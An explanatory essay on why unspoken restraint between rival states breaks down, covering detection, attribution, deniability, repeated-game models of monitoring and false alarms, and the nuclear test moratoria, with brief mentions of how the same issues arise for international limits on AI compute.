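# Why tacit restraint between rivals breaks down: observability, deniability and technological change

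## What tacit restraint is, and what counts as its collapse

Tacit restraint is when rivals without a binding agreement hold back from some act because each expects the other to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it heavily during the Cold War. At various times both refrained from testing nuclear weapons, from jamming each other's military communications and from exceeding missile limits that no treaty in force required them to keep. *Forbearance* is one party's choice not to do something it could do and might gain from. *Defection* is doing what the arrangement rules out, openly or in secret.

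Some restraints of this kind have lasted for decades, while others have broken down within a few years. Explanations for the breakdowns often focus on whether a rival can see a violation, whether the violator can deny responsibility for it, and whether new technology has changed what the violator stands to gain. Governments considering limits on advanced AI face the same issues. The computing power used to train and run AI models (*compute*) may be in data centres that a rival does not know about, and a state might interfere with a rival's project in ways that look like an ordinary fault.

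### From unspoken limits to treaties

A restraint is most tacit when nobody states it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), listed several such restraints that he saw between Washington and Moscow. Patrolling bombers stayed on their own side of certain lines, and neither country harassed the other's strategic forces or fought a hidden undersea war of attrition. As far as he knew, nobody had spelled out the rules for bombers. Each side conveyed them by following them, perhaps conspicuously.

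A declared moratorium is more explicit. A government announces that it will stop doing something, often on condition that its rival stops too. The nuclear test moratorium in force when Schelling wrote had no negotiated text and no inspectors. He still counted it as arms control, because each side would probably have resumed testing if the other had.

Spoken and written understandings that stop short of legal obligation are more explicit still. The political scientist Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gives the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis as an example. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters in which the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States pledged not to invade. The bargain also included the removal of American missiles from Turkey and Italy, but Washington thought this too embarrassing to put on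 paper. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, is another example. The US Senate never ratified it, but both countries kept certain categories of weapon within its limits for years, while accusing each other of violations.

Lawyers are still working out how to describe the written agreements in this group. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented draft conclusions on them to the UN's International Law Commission. The draft covers a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The participants' common intention, assessed case by case, distinguishes such an agreement from a treaty. Calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not settle whether it is binding, and even an explicit clause disclaiming legal force is only "normally sufficient"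 evidence that it is not.

Treaties differ from all of these less than the word "binding" suggests. No court can compel a state to perform a treaty as it can compel a firm to honour a contract, so states must enforce their own bargains. Lipson argues that a treaty's real function is to stake a government's reputation. Ratification and publication make the promise conspicuous, which makes breaking it more politically damaging. Treaties and tacit restraints therefore both depend on each party continuing to find compliance worthwhile, but governments stake less of their reputation on a tacit restraint.

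### Why states choose informality, and what they give up

Lipson finds four reasons for keeping an agreement informal: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the freedom to renegotiate, and to move quickly. Speed can matter a great deal. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete, and SALT II took seven years to negotiate and then failed in the Senate.

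One disadvantage of tacit and oral agreements is imprecision. They rarely specify what happens in unforeseen circumstances or what remedy an injured party may take. Lipson gives the example of American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which cooperate but also spy on each other. They have signed secret accords since 1951 to clarify the limits, but it remains hard to say where normal cheating ends and a serious violation begins. Informal agreements are also easier to abandon, and secret ones do little to commit the next government. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often weaken their promises by choosing nonbinding forms or leaving out monitoring, when international law already offers so little enforcement.

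Rivals with no written agreement have to communicate through their conduct. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, write that a state bargains tacitly with another when it "attempts to manipulate the latter's policy choices through its behavior" rather than relying on diplomatic exchange. They call this bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome requires some voluntary action on both sides. For example, a state at war bargains tacitly when it refrains from using its chemical weapons in the hope that its enemy will do the same.

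Downs and Rocke also cite a peacetime scheme that the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1985. As part of it, the United States would send half its missile submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and mothball half its strategic bombers. It would then give the Soviet Union six weeks to reciprocate, and make the cuts permanent if the Soviets did so. The plan included an explicit invitation, so it was not purely tacit, but few real cases are. Downs and Rocke treat tacitness as a matter of degree, with their theory becoming more relevant the more that states rely on actions.

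### Why unspoken limits settle on conspicuous lines

Rivals who cannot negotiate still have to arrive at the same limit, and Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how they might. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. These expectations alone don't determine an answer, so the parties choose one that stands out to both of them. For example, two people who must divide $100 without speaking can both choose an even split. A retreating army can stop at a river because both commanders can see that a stand there makes sense, whereas a stop in the middle of a plain looks like a pause before further retreat.

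Such limits therefore tend to mark differences of kind. Schelling's best-known illustration is poison gas, which the main European belligerents of the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. They could in principle have converged on some other rule, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defender, or no gas without warning. Some of those rules might have been fairer. But "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances, and an enemy who guesses differently will see a violation. "No gas" leaves nothing to guess. (The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical agents in war. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling replies that the protocol only gave both sides something they could keep if they chose to.)

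He read the Korean War the same way. The distinction between atomic and all other weapons held, but a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to stabilise. He expected a complete moratorium on nuclear testing to outlast a selective one, since two governments choosing their own permitted yields and altitudes would be unlikely to choose the same ones.

A conspicuous line can favor one side or be inconvenient and still be the only one available, so a party may keep to a limit it resents. A broken line is also hard to replace. Schelling thought that belligerents sometimes respect a rule mainly because, once it collapses, they may not find another in time to stop the conflict widening.

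Schelling said that the facts of Korea and of the non-use of gas did more than his reasoning to show that limited war is possible. His reasoning is a guide to where limits will form, if they form at all. Lipson is more doubtful. He accepts that tacit agreement works for simple coordination problems, but he thinks that the hard issues of international politics usually lack an obvious solution and give the parties reasons to cheat. Even when both sides can recognise a limit, they may still be tempted to cross it unseen.

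### Observability and deniability

*Observability* is how likely a rival is to detect an act, identify who did it and interpret it correctly, in time to respond. The components can fail separately.

A state must first detect an act, and every monitoring system has a *detection threshold*, a size below which it cannot reliably register one. *Attribution* means establishing who carried out or ordered a detected act, and interpretation means working out what the act amounts to. In 1985 President Reagan declared that the SS-X-25, a missile the Soviet Union was flight-testing, was a new type that SALT II prohibited. Washington had already detected and attributed the tests, so the charge depended on how it classified the missile. Timeliness also matters, because information is of little use if it arrives after the violator has secured its advantage. The extreme case is *breakout*, in which a state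 secretly prepares for an open defection.

A *false alarm*, a signal that looks like a defection when none took place, can do as much damage as a missed violation. As Lipson notes, Downs and Rocke showed that a state that punishes an apparent defection can set off a spiral of retaliation between parties that were both complying. An earlier article, *Arms Races and Cooperation* by Downs and colleagues (1985), lists four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. If a government does not fully control its own forces, a rival can correctly identify the unit that acted and still misjudge what the government intended.

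Closer inspection would reduce many of these errors, but access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets or weaknesses that a rival can exploit. This problem is known as the *transparency–security trade-off*.

*Deniability* is the ability to disclaim an act, whether or not anyone believes the denial. It differs from secrecy, which keeps the rival from knowing that the act happened. The rival may know exactly what happened and who ordered it, while the perpetrator refuses to admit it. Better sensors can expose a secret act, but they may not remove deniability if the injured government cannot publish its evidence or would rather not be pushed into responding.

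### Four outcomes that look like collapse

Writers use "collapse" for at least four different outcomes.

The plainest form of collapse is open abandonment. In late 1986 the United States exceeded the SALT II limits by putting into service another B-52 bomber armed with cruise missiles, and defended the step as a penalty for Soviet violations. Public statements and visible deployments are enough to establish this kind of collapse, though the stated reason must be checked separately.

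A government may instead violate a restraint in secret while professing to keep it. The restraint then appears intact after one side has stopped observing it, and its visible collapse may come years after the first violation. Schelling acknowledged this problem with the test moratorium. Nobody could be certain without inspection, though he thought both sides had probably kept it "except possibly for the most easily disguised tests". Proof of a secret violation has to come from archives, defectors, inspections or a second look at old sensor data. The absence of a detection is weak evidence of compliance if the violation could have fallen below the monitors' detection threshold.

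*Substitution* means moving from a restrained act to an unrestrained one that serves much the same purpose. It is likelier when the line is conspicuous, because such lines are based on a feature both sides can recognise, such as a border or a class of weapon, and that feature may not match the military purpose at stake. A state can then respect the line to the letter and pursue the purpose by other means. A sign of substitution is a rise in spending or activity in the neighbouring category at about the time the restrained activity falls.

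Finally, there may never have been any restraint to collapse. A state that lacks the means or the interest to do something is not restraining itself, so no restraint has collapsed when its abilities or interests change. Treaties raise the same problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their agreements but warn against inferring much from this, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

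Lipson applies the same scepticism to the early Cold War. The United States did nothing to aid the uprisings in Germany, Poland and Hungary during the 1950s. Lipson attributes this to prudence rather than to the unspoken rule about spheres of influence that some scholars have seen in it. In his view, intervention had poor prospects and risked war, so Washington would have stayed out whatever Moscow did elsewhere. He describes such patterns as a Nash equilibrium, in which each side is already making its best choice given the other's. The label is a little loose, since restraint that rests on a threat of retaliation can be a Nash equilibrium too, but his underlying test of whether one side's conduct depended on the other's is sound.

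Lipson suggests testing whether there was a tacit bargain by studying how governments react when the pattern of restraint breaks. If there was one, the injured party will talk of betrayal and unreturned concessions, and will show "regret and not merely surprise". SALT II qualifies by that standard, since the Reagan administration complained at length about violations of an agreement that had no legal force. But a government looking for a pretext can fake indignation. Internal records from before the break are better evidence, particularly if they show that officials had the means to act, saw an advantage in acting, and held back for fear that the rival would follow.

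### The proposed causes and their rivals

Three explanations of collapse recur.

- **Observability:** restraint fails when a party can defect without its rival detecting, attributing or understanding the act in time to respond.
- **Deniability:** restraint fails when a party can disclaim its defection, so that a rival who knows about it still finds it hard to answer.
- **Technological change:** restraint fails when new technology alters what a defection gains or costs, so that a bargain which once suited both sides no longer does.

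Lipson gives some support to the technological account, noting that uncertainty about future weapons makes states wary of long commitments and that arms treaties usually cover only known weapons for a fixed term. A tacit restraint often has no fixed term. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, finds that informal arrangements can last when the parties face a mild Prisoner's Dilemma and have outside options. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If Verdier is right, an invention that sharply raises the reward for defecting could undo a restraint even when each side can see everything the other does.

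The main rival explanations have little to do with monitoring or technology. Political relations may worsen until neither side values the other's cooperation; Lipson observes that governments facing war or economic crisis care less about a long-term reputation for reliability. Domestic politics may bring in leaders who dislike the arrangement. Military organisations may also press for an activity that suits their own doctrine and budgets, or carry it out without clear orders.

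These accounts predict different things. If poor observability is to blame, restraint should collapse first for the acts that are hardest to see. If technology is to blame, defection should follow an innovation and come from the side that benefits most. If a general souring of relations is to blame, several unrelated restraints should collapse at about the same time, including the visible ones. Some real cases fit more than one account. The bomber that broke the SALT II limits carried a fairly new kind of weapon, the official justification was Soviet cheating, and the president responsible had campaigned against the agreement before he took office.

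## Why restraint depends on detection: a model

The probability of detection needed to deter a secret defection depends on how much a government would gain by defecting, how much it would lose if its rival abandoned restraint, and how much it cares about the future. A repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, shows how these quantities are related.

### The basic condition

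Suppose two states decide in each round whether to hold back from some act. A round is the shortest time in which a rival could detect a defection and respond to it, perhaps a month or a year. While both hold back, each receives a payoff of R per round. A state that defects while its rival holds back receives T for that round. If the rival detects the defection and responds, restraint ends for good and both then receive P per round. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so each state is tempted to defect but prefers mutual restraint to losing it.

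The game has two remaining parameters. The first, the discount factor δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. The second, q, is the probability that the rival catches and answers a defection in any one round.

Now consider a single secret defection. It brings an immediate gain of T − R. With probability q it also costs the state R − P in every later round, a stream of losses worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss, which requires

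q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

A state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught faces the same condition, because each undetected round leaves it in the same position as before.

Suppose R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and δ = 0.9. The gain from one defection is 2 and the loss from ending restraint is 18, so q must be at least 2/18, or about 0.11, and quite poor monitoring is enough. If T rises to 12, the gain is 9 and q must be at least 0.5. If T rises to 25, the gain is 22, which exceeds the loss of 18, so even certain detection would not preserve restraint. With these values of R, P and δ, the limit is T = 21, and a new weapon that pushed T above it would end the restraint.

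Patience matters as much as temptation. With T back at 5, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the required q to 0.25. At δ = 0.5, the rival would have to catch every violation.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models detection as a delay instead of a probability. A state that cheats gains for a fixed time before the other can respond, and then both defect forever. Agreements are easier to enforce when that delay is shorter, the gain from cheating is smaller, non-cooperation is more harmful and governments care more about the future. With the payoffs used here and δ at 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six rounds if T is 5, but only one round if T is 12. At T = 25, the rival would have to respond before the first round was over, so a faster response might preserve restraint but better odds of detection cannot.

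More general models support the same conclusion. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023), Sugaya and Wolitzky measure a deviation's detectability by how much it changes the pattern of signals that players receive. They prove that cooperation is impossible when detectability is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026), they find a similar limit for large groups, which depends on the amount of monitoring information per player. A sensor network that provides enough information to sustain restraint between two rivals may therefore be inadequate for twenty.

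### Why detection alone is not enough

The probability q covers three things that must all go right. The rival must detect the act, attribute it to the correct state and be willing to respond. So q is a product:

q = (chance of detection) × (chance of attribution, given detection) × (chance of a response, given attribution).

Suppose a state detects 95 per cent of violations and correctly attributes 90 per cent of those, but answers only one in ten of those it attributes. Then q is about 0.086, below the 0.11 needed in the easiest case above. Detecting every violation would raise q only to 0.09. If the state instead answered half of the violations it attributed, q would be 0.43.

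Deniability works on attribution and response, so it can bring q close to zero while detection stays excellent.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, accept that weak attribution lowers the expected penalty in this way, but show that the factors also affect one another. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become bolder too. For example, American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea's own record made it a plausible culprit.

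States also blame the wrong party by honest mistake. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues find that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but that detecting more attacks whose author is hard to identify can weaken it. If the three factors were independent, better detection would always raise q and so could not weaken deterrence.

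Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. He wrote in a 1961 article that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) is about that article.

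Iklé distinguished between restoring the military situation that existed before the agreement and going further to punish the cheat. Restoration is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement. In the repeated game, harsher punishment means a lower P. If P falls from 1 to −1, the required q at T = 5 drops from 0.11 to 0.06, and even at T = 25 it falls to an attainable 0.61. But Iklé thought that to punish a cheat, the injured country would have to accept a larger defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race, and he doubted that governments would keep this up.

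Other states may not help. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its proxies of chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations) but failed to convince allies, many of whom concluded that they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that some governments presumably find it easier to argue about evidence than to agree to sanctions.

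### False alarms and punishment without cheating

The model so far leaves out false alarms. Let f be the probability that, in a round when a state has held back, its rival wrongly detects a defection and retaliates. If f is above zero, even a state that never cheats will eventually lose the benefits of restraint.

Both courses of action can be compared with receiving P forever. A state that holds back earns an extra R − P in each round until a false alarm ends the restraint. A state that cheats earns an extra T − P in each round until its rival catches it. Restraint holds if

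(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − f)) ≥ (T − P) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

Solving for q gives the earlier requirement plus an addition for false alarms:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)) + f(T − P)/(R − P).

At T = 5 the multiplier on f is 2, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 raises the required q from 0.11 to about 0.31. A state that expects punishment however it behaves has less to lose by cheating. False alarms raise the required q by more when the temptation is greater, as the table shows for R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9.

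| Payoff from defection (T) | Required q, no false alarms | Required q, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 1.05 (impossible) |
| 25 | 1.22 (impossible) | 2.42 (impossible) |

Lowering a sensor's detection threshold usually catches more violations (raising q) but also produces more false alarms (raising f). At T = 5, the change helps only if it adds more than 2 percentage points to q for each point it adds to f. At T = 12, it must add more than 5.5.

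Permanent punishment is also a wasteful response to noisy signals. With f at 0.1, restraint between two states that never cheated would last only ten rounds on average. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter 1984) models an alternative for cartels. Firms in the model agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but they cannot see one another's production. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand happens to be weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume their restraint.

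In equilibrium no firm cheats, because the extra profit from overproducing exactly balances the greater risk of setting off a price war. Price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak. The firms know that weak demand is to blame, since each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat. They still fight, because if they let low prices pass, overproducing would carry no penalty and restraint would no longer be worthwhile. Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry that has a 2.5 per cent chance each week of setting off a price war, which gives about one ten-week episode a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

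The same reasoning applies to the two states. If f is 0.1 and q is 0.5, five rounds of punishment (T = 5), followed by a return to restraint, are enough to deter cheating. The discounted value of this arrangement to each state is about 24.6. It would be 20.5 if punishment lasted forever, 30 if there were no false alarms and 10 if there were no restraint.

A lapse in restraint is therefore poor evidence that somebody cheated, and it does not necessarily mean that the restraint has collapsed. If conduct deteriorates after an ambiguous event and then recovers, the lapse may help sustain the arrangement. It is harder to imagine governments running such a scheme without talking to each other. Green and Porter accept that firms could arrive at one tacitly, but think an explicit agreement is more natural because the scheme is complicated and needs close coordination. A government would also have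 to justify penalties against a rival it believed to be innocent.

### When a successful violation cannot be undone

In the basic game, a cheat loses its advantage once its rival responds, but some violations give an advantage that lasts after they are detected. For example, a state that secretly builds its first nuclear weapon still has the weapon after its rival finds out.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build this into a model of two states. State B can secretly invest in arming, while state A watches it. The two are bargaining over something worth 1 per round in total, and A can offer B a better share in exchange for not arming. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and they fall back on conflict, an arms race or bargaining without a deal. An agreement without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, is possible if and only if

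δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The symbols, with the subscripts simplified, have these meanings:

- k is what one round of secret arming costs B.
- λ is the chance that a round of arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an unsuccessful round using only its own spies, satellites and other intelligence.
- W is B's expected payoff from conflict once it has the new weapon.
- V is B's expected payoff after A has caught and punished it.
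- S is the surplus from the deal: the full value of the disputed stakes, 1/(1 − δ), minus what A and B would together receive if the deal collapsed.
- δ is the discount factor, as before.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of a stronger position next round minus the cost of trying for it. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk. A can offer at most S, and B loses it if A learns of the cheating. A learns of it if the arming succeeds, because B then wants A to know about its new strength, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt.

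The required τ rises with how quickly B could succeed and how much difference success would make. Coe and Vaynman infer that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than an unskilled one. They also infer that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer watching than a ceiling of one hundred, since a few hidden weapons matter more when the rival is supposed to have none.

A small change to the repeated game shows why permanence matters. Suppose cheating brings nothing until it succeeds, which happens with probability λ per round, and that success then pays G per round forever. Ignoring the cost of trying, restraint holds if

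q ≥ λ(G − R) / ((1 − λ)(R − P)),

where q is now the chance of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. With R = 3, P = 1 and G = 6, the required q is 0.17 when λ is 0.1 and 0.64 when λ is 0.3. When λ is 0.5 no monitoring suffices. The discount factor has dropped out of the condition altogether. In the basic game a patient state has more to lose from being caught, but here it also has more to gain from a permanent advantage, and the two effects cancel. A long shared future therefore offers little protection against a race for a lasting lead, whether in nuclear weapons or, as some expect, in AI.

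In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring were perfect and had no side effects, however great the temptation to cheat. A would learn at once that B was arming and could respond exactly as it would have done without a deal, so neither side would risk anything by trying. In the repeated game, a strong enough temptation can prevent a deal even with perfect monitoring, because the payoffs are fixed, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model A can raise B's reward for complying. Tacit restraint is probably closer to the fixed-payoff case, since rivals who are not negotiating have few ways to agree on compensation.

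### When monitoring gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection usually fails to remedy suspicion, even when perfect monitoring would make a deal possible, because of the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector checking a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, when B opens up to inspection, A is more likely to detect secret arming but may also do better in a conflict. Openness must be high enough to deter B from cheating and low enough that A would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If openness gives away military secrets quickly, no level satisfies both conditions. Small weapons that a state can make quickly at many sites, or that resemble civilian goods, require more intrusive checks, which are more dangerous if the sites hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with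 a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place at a few large plants, while a state could hide the work on weapons at many military bases.

Tacit restraint rarely involves inspectors, so each side has to rely on what it can see for itself. Such restraint should therefore apply mainly to acts visible from outside.

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations, and those among the great powers between the world wars provide the clearest comparison. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections, because such ships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. No agreement covered armies or air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production, and conscription could quickly expand an army. France insisted on inspections, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover how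 low its stocks of war material were. That would have given France reason to doubt Britain's guarantee in the Locarno treaty against German attack.

The model explains which limits the powers agreed on better than why they ended. Warships were as easy to see in the mid-1930s as in 1922. Coe and Vaynman themselves attribute the abandonment of the naval treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan.

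Iraq faced a severe trade-off after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

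Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Iraqi officials discuss the danger of inspections to the regime. These are good evidence that the fear was real. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but this is less secure because it assumes that Washington's quarrel with Saddam was largely about weapons.

Coe and Vaynman compare American–Soviet arms talks that failed during the Cold War with similar ones that succeeded. A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, and they credit satellite surveillance with making the first SALT agreement possible a few years later. Satellites were not enough to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and later realised that it could not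 accept them itself. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled on narrower access. At the one production plant they would monitor, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones.

The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the risks of inspection, deciding that the military resisted it more to hide incompetence than to protect real strength. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, so political change may explain some of the apparent easing of the trade-off.

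### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single player with one set of preferences. Fearon writes that states "are not really unitary actors", and that the need to build agreement among agencies and interest groups can make new offers hard to make. A navy or an intelligence service may value a defection much more than the head of government does. If it acts without clear authority, the T that matters is its own, and punishment may fall on people who did not decide to cheat.

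The payoffs are not known either. Fearon notes that when scholars apply simple games to real disputes, most of the argument is about which preferences to assign. Anyone can make the model fit a collapse by saying afterwards that T must have been high. The condition is more useful for comparisons, such as checking whether restraint weakened after T rose or monitoring got worse, provided the evidence for that change does not come from the collapse itself.

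Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium too, because a state that expects its rival to defect does best by defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Cooperation was more common when it could be an equilibrium, but often most players still defected.

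Experienced players responded much more strongly to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 lifts initial cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent among people playing their first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent among people playing their fifteenth. Governments seldom get fifteen attempts, and the players in these experiments could see each other's past moves perfectly.

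The players also cooperated less when holding back alone gave them a lower payoff. That payoff does not appear in the condition for q, which assumes that each side already expects the other to hold back. Rivals who are unsure of this may refuse to start holding back, even if monitoring is good enough to sustain restraint once it exists.

Fearon also argues that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but its terms matter more, so they may hold out longer for a limit that favours them. And if they expect that nobody could enforce a limit, they have no reason to bargain seriously over it. The restraints that rivals did establish will therefore tend to be ones they thought they could monitor, and a survey of how those restraints ended will understate how often poor detection prevents restraint from forming.

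## Nuclear test moratoria: how visible is the visible case?

A nuclear explosion is the standard example of an act that a state cannot hide, and comparisons with AI training usually assume this. Seismometers on other continents can detect a large test, and a test in the atmosphere also leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect downwind. Yet visibility was not enough to sustain the first test moratorium, which lasted less than three years and ended openly. The present moratoria date from the 1990s, and the main threat to them comes from alleged explosions too small for the international monitoring network to identify.

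### The breakout of 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958. After two final Soviet tests in the first days of November, all three stopped testing for almost three years. The arrangement loosened over time. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had joined neither the talks nor the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

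Even the three governments that kept the moratorium had not agreed on what counted as a test. American designers began to suspect that a stockpiled warhead was not *one-point safe*, meaning that an accident setting off its conventional explosive at a single point might also start a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower approved secret underground experiments near Los Alamos to investigate. Some released nuclear energy, but never more than the equivalent of about half a pound of TNT. No Soviet seismometer could have registered these experiments, and without an agreed definition it was unclear whether they were tests.

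On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting that this would help the Americans and endanger the test-ban talks, and Khrushchev rebuffed him in front of the others. US officials had suspected that the Soviets might resume testing but had no firm warning. The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest nuclear explosion in history.

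This was a breakout. Moscow hid the preparations but not the tests, so in repeated-game terms the probability of detection was close to 1, and restraint still failed. The Soviet advantage came from the delay before the United States could respond in kind. The United States exploded a device underground on 15 September, but it had no atmospheric series ready until the following April, months after the Soviet one had finished.

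If Washington had seen the preparations earlier, that delay might have been shorter. But it would have had no violation to complain about, since nobody had promised not to prepare. Better intelligence may not have changed Khrushchev's mind either. The Soviet announcement blamed the French tests and the crisis over Berlin, where the Wall had gone up two weeks earlier. Khrushchev also announced the 50-megaton bomb in advance, so he evidently wanted other countries to notice it. Visibility makes defection more attractive to a state that defects partly to impress its rival.

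President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests for many months, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where explosions were easiest to detect, while still allowing underground tests. Testing then moved underground on a large scale. The German research institute SWP, in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), counts roughly 300 further underground tests by each superpower between 1974, when they agreed to cap yields at 150 kilotons, and 1990, when that agreement came into force.

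### The moratoria since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Congress made the American moratorium temporary and still allowed 15 tests, which President Clinton chose not to conduct. According to SWP, a clause in the law that is still in force allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to replace these separate promises with a binding ban. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023 to match the US position. States have a general duty not to undermine a treaty they have signed, but the restraint still rests mainly on declared moratoria. The five older nuclear powers have not openly tested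 since 1996, but India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed, have.

Stopping tests meant giving up more for some of these five than for others. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out 45, with poorer instruments. The United States also has the best substitutes for testing. Since 1992 it has conducted 34 *subcritical* experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It combines the results with old test data in computer models, as part of a programme that costs between $10 billion and $16 billion a year. China has less old data for such models, so it has more to gain from a new test.

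The line between testing and not testing is clear for large explosions but not for very small ones. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion and sets no minimum yield. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, holds in the Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five powers all understand this to exclude any self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reply in effect in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the treaty has no agreed definition and that the boundary is hard to establish technically. Even if Kimball is right, an outsider cannot see whether a very small experiment crosses the line. "No tests" is the kind of simple rule that Schelling expected to last, but for very small experiments it has some of the vagueness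 of "some gas".

### How monitors detect an underground test

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, sending out strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. An earthquake usually happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more powerful shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to judge whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. They work out its location from the arrival times at several stations and its size from the strength of the signal. Radioactive gas leaking from the site can confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

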